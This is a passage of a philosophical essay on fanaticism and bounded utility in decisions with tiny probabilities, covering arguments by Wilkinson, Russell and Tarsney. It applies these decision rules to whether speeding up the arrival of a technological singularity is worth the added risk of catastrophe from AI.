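Recklessness has equally strange consequences. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and save 2 people if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third and so on. In this version of the St. Petersburg gamble, every possible toss adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any result it can produce, and whatever number you save, you should wish to swap it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless rule leads to a gamble like this, given very weak assumptions. A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. A civilization of such people might devote nearly all its resources to looking for infinite value and never build an excellent society.

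Allowing for uncertainty about which rule is right doesn't easily solve the problem. If you give 99% of the weight to our bounded formula and 1% to the view that every life counts equally, with the scales set so that the first life saved has the same value on both, you would refuse the gamble at a payoff of 10^13 but take it at 10^14. The small share of unbounded value eventually dominates, much as a small chance of a vast payoff does. You could avoid this by acting only on the view you find most likely, but then a view you give 49% would have no influence.

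### The defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse than fanaticism. He begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria, or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. He admits his intuition favors the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities, since people handle even moderate ones badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

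His next argument is about scale. If you prefer one gamble to another, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number shouldn't reverse your preference. Under our bounded formula it does:

| | Utility of the certain rescue | Utility of the one-in-a-billion gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, or a chance of 10^10 | 1 × 10^−10 | 6.3 × 10^−10 |
| 1,000 people, or a chance of 10^13 | 1 × 10^−7 | 1 × 10^−9 |

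The odds and the ratio of payoffs are the same in both rows, yet the gamble wins in the first and loses in the second. A threshold rule avoids this reversal, but only by having the cliff described above. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either dependence on scale or extreme sensitivity to tiny differences in probability. I find dependence on scale easier to accept than he does. He assumes that each additional life adds the same value, which a defender of bounded utility may deny.

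The argument Wilkinson considers strongest involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose you reject our gamble and would still reject it whatever you learned about how well life went there. He uses a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney to show that, if your uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the gamble can still be better overall. You would then have to judge the gamble better today while knowing that years of research would change your mind, whatever it found. Wilkinson thinks it is more reasonable to accept fanaticism from the start.

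### Russell's reply

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Russell proves that the assumptions behind the Indus Valley argument contradict one another. The argument needs the principle that if A wouldn't be better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A isn't better than B now. But fanaticism violates this principle. If one of two separate St. Petersburg gambles has slightly larger payoffs, it is clearly better. But however many people you learn it would save, the number is finite, so the other gamble, with its infinite expected value, then looks at least as good. A fanatic therefore also knows in advance that learning more would change the verdict.

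Russell finds a similar problem in the complaint about distant galaxies. He starts with the St. Petersburg gamble, W, and adds one more coin toss. If it lands heads, gamble X saves one person and gamble Y saves one fewer than twice the number that W saves. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Taken alone, X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of saving 1 person, a 1/4 chance of saving 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 7 and so on, so each is worse than W. But if X is in our galaxy and Y is in a distant one, together they always save exactly twice as many people as W, the same as having W in both places. Replacing W with X here and with Y there therefore leaves the total unchanged, even though each replacement is worse on its own. So if only the number of lives matters, we can't always compare options here while ignoring what happens elsewhere.

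This doesn't refute fanaticism. Weaker versions of the same principles, which apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, are consistent with it and can even support it. Russell concludes that every consistent position is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024), a response to Wilkinson's article, appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, which had also published Wilkinson's article.

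Another of Russell's results matters more for hastening, because it concerns losses. Our bounded formula is attractive because adding a known number of distant people never changes which option is better. But if we extend it to negative numbers, it has no lower limit. A loss of a trillion lives gets a utility of 1 − e^100, or about −3 × 10^43, while no gain can have a utility above 1. Even a one-in-10^30 chance of that loss would outweigh every possible benefit. To avoid fanaticism about disasters as well, we need a formula with a lower limit, but then adding a known number of distant people can change which option is better.

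### Small changes to a middling chance

Without our gamble, there is no chance of saving the ten trillion. Real choices are seldom like that, because humanity already has some chance of a long future and a donor can only make it slightly larger or smaller. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that rules designed to reject long shots often fail to reject bets on these small changes in probability.

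Suppose the ten trillion people already have a 50% chance of being saved. You can raise this by one in a billion, or save 1,000 other people for certain. With tail discounting, the shift counts in full, because a 50% chance is nowhere near the threshold. It is worth 10,000 lives and beats the certain rescue. Squaring the probabilities gives the same result:

[(0.5 + 10^−9)² − 0.5²] × 10^13 ≈ 10,000 lives.

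Bounded utility still favors the certain rescue when the existing chance is 50%, but not when it is above 99%. In that case the total is almost certainly at the ceiling already, so saving the 1,000 people adds hardly any value.

Tarsney also explains why any rule that resists all such shifts has serious problems. If ten trillion people are certain to be saved, a trade could lower the chance of saving them by one in a billion and save 1,000 other people whatever happens. Anyone who thinks 1,000 certain lives always outweigh a one-in-a-billion shift must call this trade an improvement, and must say the same of each further trade like it. But after a billion trades, one trillion people are saved for certain and the ten trillion are lost, which is plainly worse than the start.

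### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney's own proposal relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly everyone accepts. Option A dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. In our original choice, neither option dominates, because the certain rescue is more likely to save at least 1,000 people but the gamble is more likely to save at least 1,001. If rationality requires only that you avoid dominated options, you may choose either.

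The result can change once we count everything else of value in the universe, about which we are very uncertain. Let B be the net number of good lives elsewhere, with bad lives counted as negative. The gamble now dominates if, for every number x,

P(B is up to 1,000 below x) ≤ 10^−9 × P(B is up to 10^13 below x).

Suppose that the probability of B falls by a constant factor of e for every s lives we move away from its central value, in either direction. The condition then holds if s is more than about

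1,000 / 10^−9 = 10^12 lives.

Someone whose uncertainty about the rest of the universe has a scale of several trillion lives must take the gamble. If the chance of success were one in 10^30, the scale would have to be 10^33 lives, and someone less uncertain could refuse. Under the proposal, people must follow expected value when probabilities are moderate but have more freedom when probabilities are tiny. The boundary depends on their own uncertainty rather than on an arbitrary threshold.

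The proposal's weakness is that its answer depends on the far edges of B's distribution, which nobody can observe. If B follows a bell curve, the condition fails however wide the curve is, because the probability of very bad totals falls too quickly. Russell also calls the proposal's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, since it permits people to refuse extreme gambles but doesn't require them to.

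### Which arguments for hastening survive

The $1 million project from the previous section would hasten the singularity by a day if it succeeded, while the same money could save 200 people for certain. The table compares these two uses, leaving out any harm from hastening the singularity. In the first column, the project has a one-in-100 chance of saving 170,000 people alive today. In the second, it has a one-in-10^14 chance of adding 9 × 10^17 future lives.

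| Rule | People alive today | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | hasten | hasten |
| Bounded utility, limit scale 10^10 | hasten | save the 200 |
| Threshold of one in a million | hasten | save the 200 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p^1.12 | hasten | save the 200, narrowly |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | save the 200 | save the 200 |
| Stochastic dominance | hasten if s is above 20,000 | hasten if s is above 2 × 10^16, otherwise either |

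The version of the argument that counts people alive today mostly holds under these rules, because its probabilities and payoffs are in the range where the rules resemble expected value. Only the strongest caution changes the answer, and even then hastening would be the better choice if the project had a one-in-ten chance of success.

Adding the risk of catastrophe makes more difference. The earlier project, with an expected gain of 3,400 lives, had a break-even risk of about 4 in 10 million. We can treat that gain as a 20% chance of saving 17,000 people. Our bounded formula lowers the break-even risk to 2.7 in 10 million, because it makes losing everyone slightly worse than in proportion to the number of deaths. Squaring the probabilities lowers it to about 4 in 100 million, because this reduces the weight of the chance of success and doubles the weight of a small chance of disaster.

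A threshold can have the opposite effect. People who ignore any added risk below one in a million will approve a project that saves an expected 3,400 lives but adds a risk of 9 in 10 million, or about 7,400 expected deaths. This is Kosonen's dilemma with harms in place of benefits. If 100,000 people each added a one-in-10-million risk and ignored it, together they would add a risk of about 1%, or 82 million expected deaths. A threshold therefore makes more sense for the total risk from AI than for each person's share of it.

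When applied to future people, the threshold and the risk-weighted formulas exclude less than the table suggests. If someone thinks humanity has a 10% chance of settling the stars and a project has a 1% chance of bringing that forward, the combined chance is one in 1,000. A threshold of one in a million doesn't exclude that, and neither risk-weighted formula does when the payoff is this large. These rules mainly exclude arguments that depend on unlikely assumptions, such as the highest estimates of how many minds the universe could hold.

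If utility is bounded, starting a day earlier is worth practically nothing under our formula, because the additional 9 × 10^17 lives are added only to a future already vast enough to be at the ceiling. Survival keeps nearly all its value because it takes humanity from an empty future to a full one. Someone who limits the value of future lives in this way therefore has even less reason to trade safety for speed than someone who counts every life.
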